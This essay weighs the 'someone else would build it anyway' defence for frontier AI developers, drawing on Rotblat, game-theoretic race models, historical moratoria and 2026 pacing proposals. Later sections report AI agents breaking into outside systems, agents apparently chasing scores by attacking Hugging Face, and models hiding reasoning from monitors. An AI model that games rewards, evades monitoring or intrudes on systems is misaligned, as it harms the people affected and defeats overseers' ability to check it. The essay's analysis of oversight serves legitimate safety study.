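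An applicant to an AI company should test the claim that someone else would do the job anyway for both capabilities work and safety work. Some people assume they are replaceable when they help make models more powerful but irreplaceable when they help make them safe. Both could be true, if many more people want to train models than to test them, but each assumption needs its own evidence.

Judging one worker at a time can also hide the harm a whole industry does. A post on the Oxford Uehiro Centre's blog quotes a Wall Street veteran who said that, to undo the damage they had caused, everyone in mortgage securitisation would have to give more to charity than they had ever made.

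### Joseph Rotblat and the German bomb

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, joined the effort to build an atomic bomb because he feared that Germany would build one first, and he left when he learned that it wouldn't. He told the story in *Leaving the bomb project* (1985), part of which the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History has published as *Rotblat Account*. He and his colleagues thought that only a bomb of their own could deter Hitler from using one. "We needed the bomb so that it would not be used," he wrote in *Menacing monster with 70,000 heads* (Times Higher Education, 1996).

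In March 1944 General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, remarked over dinner that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviet Union, which was then an ally. By the end of the year it was clear Germany had abandoned its bomb project. Rotblat asked to leave and sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve. According to Holdren's *Retrospective*, he was the only scientist to leave the Manhattan Project on moral grounds.

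Rotblat asked why others stayed, since many of them had joined for the same reason. The most common answer was curiosity about whether the calculations would prove right. Some thought the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan. Others agreed that the work should have stopped but were afraid of damaging their careers. He thought most scientists were content to let somebody else decide how to use their work.

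According to Rotblat's 1996 article, the German bomb project had in effect folded by 1942, before the Manhattan Project started in earnest, but the Allied scientists didn't find out for years. They had good reason to fear a German bomb, because they couldn't see inside the German programme. But they had no agreement about what they would do if the fear turned out to be false.

His story suggests a test for anyone who relies on a claim about rivals, which is whether they have said in advance what fact would end their justification and how they would find out. An AI developer could promise to stop or slow down if its main rivals accepted limits that outsiders could check, or fell more than a stated number of months behind. Amodei's promise to stop doesn't pass this test because it depends on whether people can build AI safely, so it would not be triggered even if every rival gave up.

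Rotblat's departure also had almost no influence on his colleagues, though Glover expected such influence to be one of the benefits of refusing. An intelligence officer ordered Rotblat not to discuss his reasons, and he agreed to say that he was worried about his wife, whom he had left in Poland.

### What remains when others fill most of the gap

Even if others take over, they rarely replace all of a person's work. Glover uses an example to show why even a small difference matters. A hundred armed bandits raid a village of a hundred people, and each steals one villager's lunch of a hundred beans. The next week they feel guilty, so each takes a single bean from every bowl instead. No villager can notice the loss of one bean, but they all go hungry again. Glover concludes that when a harm is a matter of degree, each person is responsible for a share of it, however small.

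The speed of AI progress is also a matter of degree. Suppose that at the current pace, the first AI systems capable of causing a catastrophe are 60 months away. A company that contributes 20 per cent of that progress closes, and its rivals hire its staff, win its customers and replace 80 per cent of its contribution. The field loses the other 20 per cent of that contribution, which is 4 per cent of its speed. Reaching the same point then takes 60 ÷ 0.96 = 62.5 months, a delay of two and a half months.

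If T is the original time, s is the company's share of progress and r is the fraction that others replace, the delay is:

T × s(1 − r) ÷ (1 − s(1 − r))

Amodei wrote in September that an extra year or two spent on alignment could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. Suppose a 20-month delay would cut the chance of disaster from 10 to 5 per cent, and that every month helps equally. Each month of delay would then lower the chance by a quarter of a percentage point.

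| Fraction that others replace | Delay | Fall in the chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | None | None |
| 90% | 1.2 months | 0.3 points |
| 80% | 2.5 months | 0.6 points |
| 50% | 6.7 months | 1.7 points |

If a disaster would kill all eight billion people alive, a delay of 2.5 months would save about 50 million lives on average. But if advanced AI would save a million lives a month, postponing it would also lead to 2.5 million deaths. On these assumptions the company should close, even though its rivals would replace most of its work.

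Counting safety research can reverse that result. Suppose the same company does a third of the world's useful safety research and others would replace only half of it. Closing the company then slows safety research by a sixth. In the 62.5 months before the dangerous systems arrive, researchers do about 52 months' worth of work at the old speed, compared with 60 months' worth if the company had stayed open. Closing helps only if it slows safety research by a smaller percentage than it slows progress in capabilities.

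The company's safety researchers might continue their work elsewhere, in universities or as outside evaluators, which would reduce the loss. The calculation also ignores how rivals would behave with one competitor fewer, which could matter more than anything it includes. But it does show that a company defending its presence has to establish that its safety work would be harder to replace than its models, not just that others would replace it. A company that tells investors its models are well ahead will also find it hard to convince critics that the field would move just as fast without it.

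### When every developer believes it

George's rival would take the weapons job whatever George believed. By contrast, each AI developer is one of the "others" whose work the rest cite as a reason to continue. Six developers might each be willing to stop if the other five did. Each could truthfully say that the others are still building, but only because all six continue for that reason.

Glover calls self-reinforcing effects like this spirals. In a run on a currency, each person who refuses to buy lowers confidence, which makes the next person less willing to buy. A new AI company can have the same effect, since it gives every existing developer one more reason to think that stopping would be pointless. Glover warns that people usually can't tell where a spiral will begin or how fast it will go, so it is hard to predict whether one company's withdrawal would start a spiral in the opposite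 direction.

It doesn't follow that a developer should stop alone. Glover finds the question "What if everyone did that?" a poor guide to action. A country in a nuclear stand-off that asked this question, and ignored how its enemies would really behave, might disarm alone and be wiped out. A developer that fears a similar outcome can still promise to stop if the others do, and help design a way to check that everyone has kept the promise. If every developer publicly backed a joint pause, as Hassabis has, people could see how much of the race depends on what developers believe the others will do.

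Zuckerberg doesn't share the other AI leaders' fears, so he has no reason to stop if they do. Aditya Sinha, a policy specialist, wrote in The New Indian Express that the heads of Meta, Nvidia and Musk's AI company telephoned President Trump in August 2026 and stopped a plan for the industry to regulate itself. They argued that it would entrench the three leading developers. A month later, Musk publicly agreed with Amodei that AI development needed to slow down.

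Politicians can also make the belief come true. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) analysed the US Senate's 2023 and 2024 hearings on AI. Altman told senators that OpenAI could either release its systems gradually, giving people time to adjust, or build something extremely powerful in secret and release it all at once. He left out the option of not building it. Senator Richard Blumenthal said of a pause, "I don't think it's going to happen." The paper argues that belief in inevitability made the senators' work easier, because they did not have to write laws about something they thought nobody could stop.

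Glover ended his essay by suggesting, half-jokingly, that when the excuse succeeds, it may sometimes be better not to publish the fact. Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021), a set of notes for an ethics course, explains that people would otherwise use bad versions of the argument to justify all kinds of terrible behaviour. Leaders of AI companies have instead made the argument famous.

### When scientists and states held back

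In 1974 a group of biologists led by Paul Berg asked scientists around the world to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA, a technique that joins genes from different organisms, because they worried that altered bacteria might escape and spread disease. Scientists complied. In February 1975 a conference at Asilomar in California replaced the moratorium with safety rules that were stricter for riskier experiments, and the work went ahead. Because the moratorium covered only a few kinds of experiment and lasted only months, it is a good precedent for pacing research but not for banning it permanently.

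Restraint on human cloning has lasted much longer. After scientists in Scotland cloned Dolly the sheep, dozens of countries banned cloning to produce a child, and nobody has credibly shown that a cloned child exists. But cloning was also unreliable and offered no country or company much of an advantage. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui broke a similar taboo when he announced the birth of babies whose genes he had edited. A Chinese court sent him to prison, and his announcement did not start a race to produce more gene-edited babies.

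The United States gave up biological weapons in 1969, and three years later countries began signing a treaty that banned them. A few determined people helped bring this about. The biologist Matthew Meselson, who had raised the issue with officials in the 1960s, recalls in Statecraft's *How to ban biological weapons* that no government group was responsible for it and that only he and "a few pals here and there" found it interesting.

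The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then secretly expanded its own programme into the largest in history. Another country did build the weapons anyway. But the United States lost little by giving them up, because it had nuclear weapons and saw little military use for germs. Even a correct prediction that a rival will build something isn't enough to justify building it too, because that also depends on what the rival would gain.

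After the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in 1949, the United States began a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb, despite strong opposition from Robert Oppenheimer, who had led the wartime laboratory at Los Alamos. The arms race that followed lasted about 40 years and cost the United States some $4 trillion, according to the history Rotblat was reviewing. Rotblat thought scientists had helped keep it going, partly because they enjoyed turning new technical ideas into working weapons.

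Even then the nuclear powers managed some restraint. In 1963 they agreed to stop testing in the atmosphere, in space and under water. They left out underground tests because, as Sinha points out, nobody could detect those from a distance.

In these cases restraint lasted when cheating brought little advantage or when others could detect it. Advanced AI offers much larger rewards than cloning or germ weapons did, and its development is hard to monitor. Sinha observes that, from outside, a data centre training a new model looks the same as one answering users' questions.

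### The argument about China

Amodei writes that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first", which in practice mainly means China. The argument depends on how close China is, what its government wants, and what would happen if it won.

The gap between American and Chinese AI companies seems small. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) estimated that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and want a worldwide halt, so they had no motive to make a pause look useless. But the estimate is a year old, and Amodei writes that AI has advanced much faster since the summer of 2026, so the gap may have changed.

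If the estimate is still about right, a long American pause would not keep the world's most capable AI from advancing. But the estimate is only of how soon a Chinese company could reach the point where the Americans stopped, and going further might take longer without a leader to follow. The Soviet Union had a leader to follow when it built its first atomic bomb. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who spied for it, passed on the exact dimensions of the American plutonium bomb. Soviet scientists tested a copy four years after Hiroshima, although Groves had expected them to need 20 years, as Rotblat recounts. AI companies can learn from a rival by training a model on the answers of the rival's model, a practice called distillation, which Amodei wants a crackdown on. Some of China's speed therefore probably comes from American progress, though nobody knows how much.

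China's intentions are harder to measure. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that if China has no plan to quickly build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most kinds of thinking, other countries have no urgent reason to race. The paper also argues that a race makes sense only if the winner would gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so great that nobody could resist it. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs for four years and did not gain such an advantage. Superintelligence might be different, and many American leaders assume that it is. Trump has said, "Whoever wins AI, wins," according to The New Indian Express.

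*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if they thought falling behind a rival was unacceptable. The argument for beating China is mainly about which government should hold power over AI, and it gives a good reason to worry about surveillance, repression and war. But if the danger is a system that nobody can control, beating China helps only if the American developer is more careful, and racing makes it harder to be careful.

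People also use the argument whatever the size of the lead. When the lead is small, they say there is no time to slow down, and when it is large, they say it is too valuable to lose. Anyone who makes the argument seriously should be able to say how many months of lead would be enough to slow down. Amodei comes closer to this than most, because he wants to widen the lead by limiting chip sales and use some of it for safety.

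Sinha doubts that this would work. He cites a mathematical model of a two-country race in which the country behind stops racing when it becomes more afraid of a catastrophe, not when it runs short of chips. By his count, Amodei's September essay spends three paragraphs on chips and one sentence on sharing information about incidents with Beijing. Amodei's November essay, however, welcomes a hotline between the United States and China for reporting AI incidents, which the White House announced in September.

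Scher and colleagues think the two countries could go much further. Training the strongest models takes thousands of expensive, specialised chips, so governments could find the chips and send inspectors to watch how companies use them. Their draft agreement would ban anyone from keeping more than 16 top-end chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025) outside a monitored site. They admit that the political will for such a deal doesn't exist yet and that better training methods could make it less effective. But proposing limits that both sides could inspect would test the claim about China better than any estimate of the gap. If China refused, that would strengthen the case for staying ahead. If it accepted and kept to the limits, American developers could no longer use China as a reason to keep going.

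## Estimating what another safety-minded developer does to the race

Even if rivals would build advanced AI anyway, they may build it differently when a new company joins them. They may copy its precautions, or hurry to beat one more competitor. Whether taking part lowers the total risk, as the founders assume, depends on which effect is larger. Researchers have explored this with simple mathematical models, and Anthropic's first five years provide some evidence about what happens in practice.

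### A race between similar teams

Two years before OpenAI existed, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the precipice*, modelled several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. The race works as follows:

1. Each team has a capability, c, which is a random number between 0 and µ. When µ is high, skill and resources mostly decide the race. When it is low, cutting corners does.
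2. Each team chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (full precautions).
3. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s. The team with the highest score builds AI first.
4. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.
5. A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. When e is 1, losing to a rival is as bad as a disaster. When e is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins.

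Each team picks the safety level that is best for it given what the others pick, so the result is a Nash equilibrium. In the simplest version, nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own, so all the teams choose the same safety level, s.

To find that number, imagine that one of n teams lowers its safety level by a tiny amount, ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning instead of losing to a rival is worth s × e, so the team gains ε × s × e/µ. But the team would have won anyway one time in n, and in those cases it has added ε to the chance of a disaster, which costs it ε/n. At the equilibrium the gain equals the cost:

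s × e/µ = 1/n, so s = µ/(e × n)

The chance of disaster is therefore 1 − µ/(e × n), or zero if µ is at least e × n.

With µ and e both at 1, two teams each choose a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50 per cent. Three teams each choose 0.33, and the chance is 67 per cent. A third team makes the race more dangerous because reducing safety improves a team's chance of winning by as much as before, but the team is now less likely to win, so its own carelessness is less likely to cause the disaster.

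Armstrong and colleagues also found that the danger increases when teams know one another's capabilities. If every team knows all the others' capabilities, the chance of disaster is 67 per cent with two teams and 75 per cent with three. Adding teams reduces the danger in one special case, when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than cutting corners on safety.

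### A newcomer that takes more care

Armstrong and colleagues give every team the same values, so they don't show what happens when one cares more about safety. Their method can be extended to that case by adding a third team that takes full precautions whatever the others do, while keeping µ and e at 1 and again assuming that nobody knows how capable anyone is. The two original teams then face another rival, so they lower their safety level from 0.50 to 0.48. The third team wins only about 4 per cent of the time, because its precautions make it slow. The chance of disaster stays at about 50 per cent.

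Even a less rigid newcomer, which founders might consider more sensible, can make disaster more likely. Suppose it wants only to avoid a disaster, doesn't mind who wins, and chooses its safety level accordingly. It drops that level to 0.68, because taking some risk is better than leaving the race to less careful teams. Those teams respond by dropping theirs to 0.43, and the chance of disaster rises to 54 per cent, higher than if the newcomer had stayed out.

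| Who is racing | Chance of disaster, µ = 1 | Chance of disaster, µ = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Two ordinary teams | 50% | 25% |
| Three ordinary teams | 67% | 50% |
| Two ordinary teams and one that always takes full precautions | 50% | 31% |
| Two ordinary teams and one that wants only to avoid disaster | 54% | 31% |
| One ordinary team and one that always takes full precautions | 12% | 5% |

A careful newcomer does much less harm than a careless one, but it lowers the risk substantially only if it replaces a careless team. Anthropic and Safe Superintelligence increased the number of teams instead, because their founders left OpenAI and it carried on. Armstrong and colleagues recommended encouraging teams to merge, and thought splitting them would help only in very specific situations.

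These percentages are not forecasts, and they depend heavily on several assumptions. One is that precautions only slow a team down. Amodei effectively rejects this in his "race to the top" argument, because he thinks a reputation for safety attracts recruits and customers, which would make a careful company faster.

Another assumption is that a team's precautions protect only its own AI. If the newcomer publishes safety research that rivals use, it can lower the risk even if it loses the race. It could also lower enmity, for example by building trust or agreeing on common aims. When µ is 1, three teams are safer than the original two if enmity (e) falls below two-thirds, and when e is 0.5 the chance of disaster is 33 per cent.

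The model also makes extra teams look safer than they are by assuming that only the winner's AI can cause a disaster. In July 2026, agents from two competing companies broke into outside systems. On the other hand, *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) notes that the model treats a disaster as equally bad for every firm. A real company has more reason to be careful, because it also faces lawsuits and lost customers after its own accidents.

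### A leader and a laggard

The teams in that model can't agree to stop. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) studied when stopping would be in the interest of two rival states. Most of the researchers work at KU Leuven in Belgium, and two work at Max Tegmark's Future of Life Institute.

Each state either pauses or races, and a racing state that wins has a 15 per cent chance of losing control of its AI. The best choice depends on the size of the leader's advantage, how much the winner gains over the loser, how uncertain the technology is, and how bad a loss of control would be. The researchers measure that last cost, C, against the value of winning safely, so a C of 2 means that losing control is twice as bad as winning is good. There are four possible outcomes:

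| Outcome | What the leader does | What the laggard does |
|---|---|---|
| Safe Harmony | Pauses | Pauses |
| Trust | Pauses if it trusts the laggard to pause | Pauses if it trusts the leader to pause |
| Subversion | Pauses | Races, hoping to overtake |
| Preemption | Races | Races |

Their formulas show how much fear each outcome requires. In a race where the winner gains everything and there is little uncertainty about the technology (a σ of 0.1 in their notation), two equally matched states both race when C is below about 1.6. Between about 1.6 and 9, each will pause only if it expects the other to. Above about 9, each will pause even if the other races.

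If the leader has an advantage that would win it 88 per cent of races run on equal terms, it pauses on its own once C reaches about 1.4, but the laggard keeps racing until C reaches about 3.6.

A newcomer that catches up with the leader therefore removes the lead that would have made it easier to pause. This lesson carries over only loosely from states to companies, because a government can force companies to stop. But Roussel and colleagues expect that adding players would also make pausing rational in fewer cases.

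They hope that governments are becoming more afraid, and they cite opinion polls, expert warnings, and the safety institutes that governments set up from 2023 onward. But most of that evidence predates the summer of 2026, and in September President Trump rejected a slowdown.

Fear of a catastrophe may not be enough to restrain developers anyway. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), the players race however large the catastrophe is, because coming second is so bad for them. Both papers assume that a disaster would hurt everyone, but they reach opposite conclusions about whether the prospect of a large enough one would hold anybody back. So a newcomer can't count on its warnings alone to slow its rivals.

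### What rivals have copied

The best-known example of a race to the top is the spread of safety frameworks, published company policies that tie model capabilities to required safeguards. Anthropic published its framework in September 2023. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, from May 2025, described it as the first of its kind and reported that other leading companies followed. OpenAI published one in December 2023, Google DeepMind in May 2024, and Meta in February 2025, the same month xAI published a draft.

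That order fits Amodei's account, but the rivals had other reasons too. The evaluation organisation METR, then called ARC Evals, was promoting such policies to the whole industry. The British government asked leading developers to publish their safety policies before its summit in November 2023. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish frameworks by the Paris summit in February 2025. Meta and xAI published theirs around that deadline, so government pressure explains their timing better than Anthropic's example does. OpenAI is the strongest case for Anthropic's influence, because it published its framework within three months of Anthropic's.

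Copying a document also takes little effort, and a company can rewrite a voluntary policy when it becomes inconvenient. Obsolete found that Anthropic had done this with one of its promises.

Embedded evaluators spread faster. Altman promised them on the same day as Amodei, although he also said that pacing had been a main topic at OpenAI for weeks, according to Outlook India. Seventeen days later the heads of Google, Meta and xAI signed a White House accord that included outside auditors, though auditors don't necessarily have the same access as employees.

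Mowshowitz praises the reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and sometimes Google publish on the dangers of particular models. He doubts that requiring them would achieve much at xAI or Meta, which could easily game them. So the practice has spread least among the companies that most need persuading, and furthest among those whose leaders had already signed the 2023 extinction statement.

In November 2026 OpenAI set the example and Anthropic followed. OpenAI published figures on how well its models had learned from their training text, although this showed competitors where it stood. Twelve days later Anthropic published its own figures, and Kaplan (2026) wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that he was "responding in kind". This is unusually clear evidence that developers copy each other's openness, because Kaplan gave the reason himself. It also means that Anthropic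 isn't the only company that can lead a race to the top.

### What Anthropic's arrival sped up

Amodei concedes that being in front speeds up the whole field, but he believes Anthropic's record justifies the strategy overall. He must therefore think the good influence outweighs the extra speed, though he doesn't estimate the size of either.

The clearest case of acceleration is the release of ChatGPT. The Atlantic reported in November 2023 that OpenAI's leaders had rushed it out a year earlier after hearing that Anthropic was developing a chatbot. Anthropic had an early version of Claude by then and had held it back, partly to avoid setting off a race, but if the report is right, a rumour was enough to start one. OpenAI had the technology and would probably have released a chatbot before long, so Anthropic sped up the release by months at most. Those months still mattered, because ChatGPT's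 success prompted Google and others to hurry.

Anthropic has since become one of the two companies that set the pace. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) counted five companies able to spend the billions needed for a leading model, and judged that three of them were getting little for their money. It described the contest between OpenAI and Anthropic as the most important one. On this account, OpenAI would have had a much more comfortable lead and less reason to hurry without Anthropic, though it might not have used that lead to be more cautious.

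The same article gives a reason to doubt that any one company matters so much. By the time ChatGPT appeared, factories were making tens of millions of suitable chips a year, vast amounts of text were digital, and most office work was done on computers. The article estimates that the world's AI computing capacity has grown a thousandfold since the start of 2022. A boom with these causes would have happened without Anthropic, though perhaps more slowly.

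Money and staff are harder to assess. In autumn 2023 Amazon agreed to invest up to $4 billion in Anthropic and Google up to $2 billion. Both companies wanted to compete with Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI, and might otherwise have spent the money on another developer or on their own models. Anthropic has also hired many researchers from its rivals, which doesn't increase the number of people working on frontier AI. But its safety mission probably also attracts some people who would not otherwise have worked in the field, and they do add to the total.

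A leader also speeds up companies that it never meant to help. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, from December 2026, estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind American developers, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't follow them. Chinese companies can distill American models, copy efficiency improvements that American companies have already shown to work, and read about promising techniques.

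If the estimate is right, American leaders have roughly halved the gap that they cite as a reason to hurry. Anthropic is responsible for only part of that, since competitors could have learned from OpenAI and Google anyway.

### Proposals to slow down together

Both race models suggest that agreements can do what a careful newcomer can't do alone. The companies have proposed several since June 2026, when Anthropic asked for the option of an industry-wide pause. Anthropic pledged to slow down only if every rival did the same. The critic who writes Tech Trenches called this "a pledge that never has to be kept, because one of them never will", and repeated the line in *Same Song, New Ticker*.

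A conditional commitment can be useful in the outcome that Roussel and colleagues call Trust, where each side is willing to pause but needs to know that the other will. To make Anthropic's pledge work, the companies would have to list who counts as a rival, define what a pause forbids, and let someone confirm that nobody is secretly training a model. Without the list and the definition, any company can say that the condition hasn't been met.

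Amodei's September plan has three steps. Companies would allow embedded evaluators, developers in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and governments would then seek an understanding with China. A company can take only the first step on its own. Rivals who agree to hold back their products may break competition law, so Amodei says some forms of coordination will need government support. The evaluators could check whether a company kept to a limit, but the companies would first have to agree on how to measure the rate of progress.

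Devor reported in *Anthropic CEO calls for global AI slowdown to prevent internet ‘swarm’ threat* that Altman had told OpenAI's employees the day before that the company was open to slowing down but he worried competitors wouldn't coordinate. But Trump rejected the slowdown plan, and China's Global Times called it an attempt to curb China's AI development, Alberto reported in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

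The ChinaTalk estimate suggests that the United States may not need China's agreement to start pacing. If Chinese developers depend on following American ones, they would slow down too. According to ChinaTalk, limits on computing power or automated research would shrink the American lead but probably not eliminate it. If American companies kept building at full speed but delayed their releases, they would probably keep the lead, because Chinese companies would have fewer new models to learn from. But that wouldn't be pacing, because capabilities would keep growing inside the American companies.

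### What the companies released after calling for caution

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, ten days after Amodei's essay. It released Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading, as Tech Trenches points out.

OpenAI's record is similar, except that it reportedly gave up one release over safety. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for "extreme caution" on 6 September, days after the company released GPT-6 Astra. Later in September, the month of its training pause, OpenAI dropped plans to release a successor because the model had done worse in safety tests, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026). By mid-November it had released GPT-6.2 Astra.

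The releases don't show that the companies' calls for a slower pace were insincere. The companies had probably trained some of these models before making those calls, and Amodei had said that progress would still seem fast. But customers of both companies kept getting more capable models during the first two months.

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic would wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to help develop the next one. He recommended that the law require 60 to 90 days. The company had also paused the general release of new frontier models, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. The same month, METR found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help.

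Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic can check these delays. Anthropic set the original date for training its next model, the new date, and the standard for being ready. It also decides which research counts as safety work and is therefore allowed during the 14 days. The training delay is more credible because Anthropic mentioned it in the prospectus it filed in October, before selling its shares, and a false statement there could have led to legal trouble. An evaluator could check the 14-day rule by comparing the date Anthropic finished a model with records of the jobs the model then did.

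### The White House accord

On 29 September Trump and six company leaders signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page list of voluntary promises. The signatories were Amodei, Musk, Zuckerberg, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Sundar Pichai of Google and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, attended but didn't sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

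The companies promised four layers of checks. They would monitor what their models can do and whether the models behave as intended, have an internal team confirm that the monitoring works, bring in an independent outside auditor, and have a committee of independent directors oversee the whole process. IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that they also agreed to meet regularly to set standards, and that the accord's text allows for turning the promises into law later.

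None of the four layers limits how fast a company can develop AI. Basu (2026) summed up the terms in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Trump called the accord "morally binding", but no court can enforce it.

Outsiders could verify part of it fairly easily by asking each company to name its auditor and its committee members. Finding out whether the audits are any good would be harder, because the auditors report to the company's board. The public would need to see the auditors' findings and know what they had access to.

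Even so, the accord got Musk and Zuckerberg to accept outside auditors on paper. Regular meetings sponsored by the president also give the companies a safer place to discuss common standards than they had before, but the companies would still need legal protection to agree on limits.

### Choosing what to limit

OpenAI's November proposal came closest to defining an agreed limit. Pachocki suggested limits based partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next token, or small piece of text. A lower score means better predictions. Companies measure perplexity after pretraining, when a model learns from a vast quantity of text, and before reinforcement learning, when they reward the model for doing tasks well.

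OpenAI's scale measures loss, the logarithm of perplexity. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and could hold a fluent conversation, while GPT-4 scored about 0.91 and could reason through problems in writing. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki wrote that transformative abilities in mathematics and cybersecurity had emerged below 0.8. A model at about 0.76 began answering long-standing mathematical questions one after another, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*. Pachocki expects more new abilities between 0.68 and 0.70 but doesn't know what they will be.

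Developers would agree not to go below a certain score until they could monitor their models well enough. Today they rely heavily on reading a model's written reasoning for signs of misconduct, and Pachocki suggested that they might have to invent a successor to this method before going further. Altman and Brockman endorsed the idea eight days later. They complained that OpenAI often has to make safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories follow comparable standards, a problem that a shared limit would solve.

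Even if developers agreed on a first limit, they would have trouble checking whether they met it. Microsoft's AI chief objects that companies' scores are not directly comparable, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*. Exame reported that OpenAI's scores come from a fixed sample of its private code. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, adds that companies divide text into tokens differently, which changes the score. To verify a limit, a neutral body would have to keep a secret collection of text, correct for differences in tokenization, and test every company's models before reinforcement learning.

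By publishing the scores, OpenAI could also make the race worse unless an agreement follows. In the race that Armstrong and colleagues describe, teams take more risks when they know how close their rivals are.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December that perplexity was an excellent research tool but a poor basis for a limit on its own. His main objection is that reinforcement learning can make a model much more capable without changing its perplexity. He compared OpenAI's published losses with scores on an index that combines many tests of ability. The Chinese technology site IT之家 gave the figures in *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*:

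| OpenAI model | Loss after pretraining (lower is better) | Capability index (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the more capable model. Kaplan found the same pattern at Anthropic, where three successive Claude models had almost identical losses while their index scores rose from 130 to 140. He also warned that companies could manipulate the measure, and that a limit on pretraining would push them to do more reinforcement learning. Badly designed rewards in reinforcement learning can teach agents to chase scores, as OpenAI's agents seemed to be doing when they attacked Hugging Face.

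Limiting computing power wouldn't solve the problem either. Kaplan disclosed that Anthropic had trained most of its 2026 models with fewer than 10²⁶ calculations, the threshold in California's AI safety law.

The two companies disagree less than this exchange might suggest, since Pachocki wanted to combine perplexity with other measurements and Kaplan would rely more on those other measurements. According to IT之家, Kaplan suggested testing finished models, checking directly whether they can evade monitoring, and tracking how much AI speeds up research. He also wants outside auditors based inside AI companies, and a delay before a company uses a new model to build its successor.

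Almost all of these require access to things only the developer has. Outsiders can test the abilities of a model already on sale, but the models that matter most for recursive self-improvement are the ones a company uses internally first. Auditors would need to test those models, and would need research records to judge how much faster the research was going.

OpenAI's condition for going further may be the hardest part to verify. Kaplan accepts that stronger models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down, and says Mythos 5.1 is better than earlier models at controlling what it writes when told to. He thinks developers can still catch specific misconduct, such as tampering with a test, by strengthening the monitoring systems as the models grow. An auditor who saw no misconduct in a model's written reasoning would still have to find out whether the model was behaving well or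 had become better at hiding misconduct.

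## Weighing the moral objections, for founders and for staff

Even if a company has shown that its taking part lowers the total risk from AI, it could still be acting wrongly. In a well-known example from moral philosophy, a surgeon could save five patients by killing one healthy person and transplanting the organs. The operation would save more lives than it took, but almost everyone thinks it would be wrong. AI founders don't set out to kill anyone, but critics can still object that they endanger people who never agreed to it, that they share in a wrong even if others would commit it without them, or that they choose a lesser evil they helped to make necessary.

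### Putting people at risk without their consent

In September 2026 Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, told the United Nations that OpenAI's agents had broken into a government health data portal. OpenAI apologised and promised a task force with local experts, the Hindustan Times reported in *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk*. Nobody had asked Australians whether they accepted the risk of such a break-in.

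A company can apologise for a break-in and pay for the damage, but some injuries are beyond compensation. Robert Nozick recognised this in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), where he asked whether people may impose risks on others if they compensate those they harm. AI companies could cause such injuries. Anthropic admitted in the prospectus for its share sale that "potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate" might be unable to cover the losses from a catastrophe, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*.

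The usual reply is that requiring everyone's consent would ban almost everything, because even drivers and airlines endanger strangers without asking them. In "Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance" (2003), the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson proposed a more practical rule, that a person may be exposed to a risk if it belongs to a fair system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. People accept traffic, for example, because they also use the roads.

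Whether AI passes Hansson's test depends on who is asking. Suppose advanced AI has a chance p of killing everyone soon, and otherwise gives each person g extra years of life. Someone with y years left gains on average only if:

(1 − p) × g > p × y, which means p < g ÷ (g + y)

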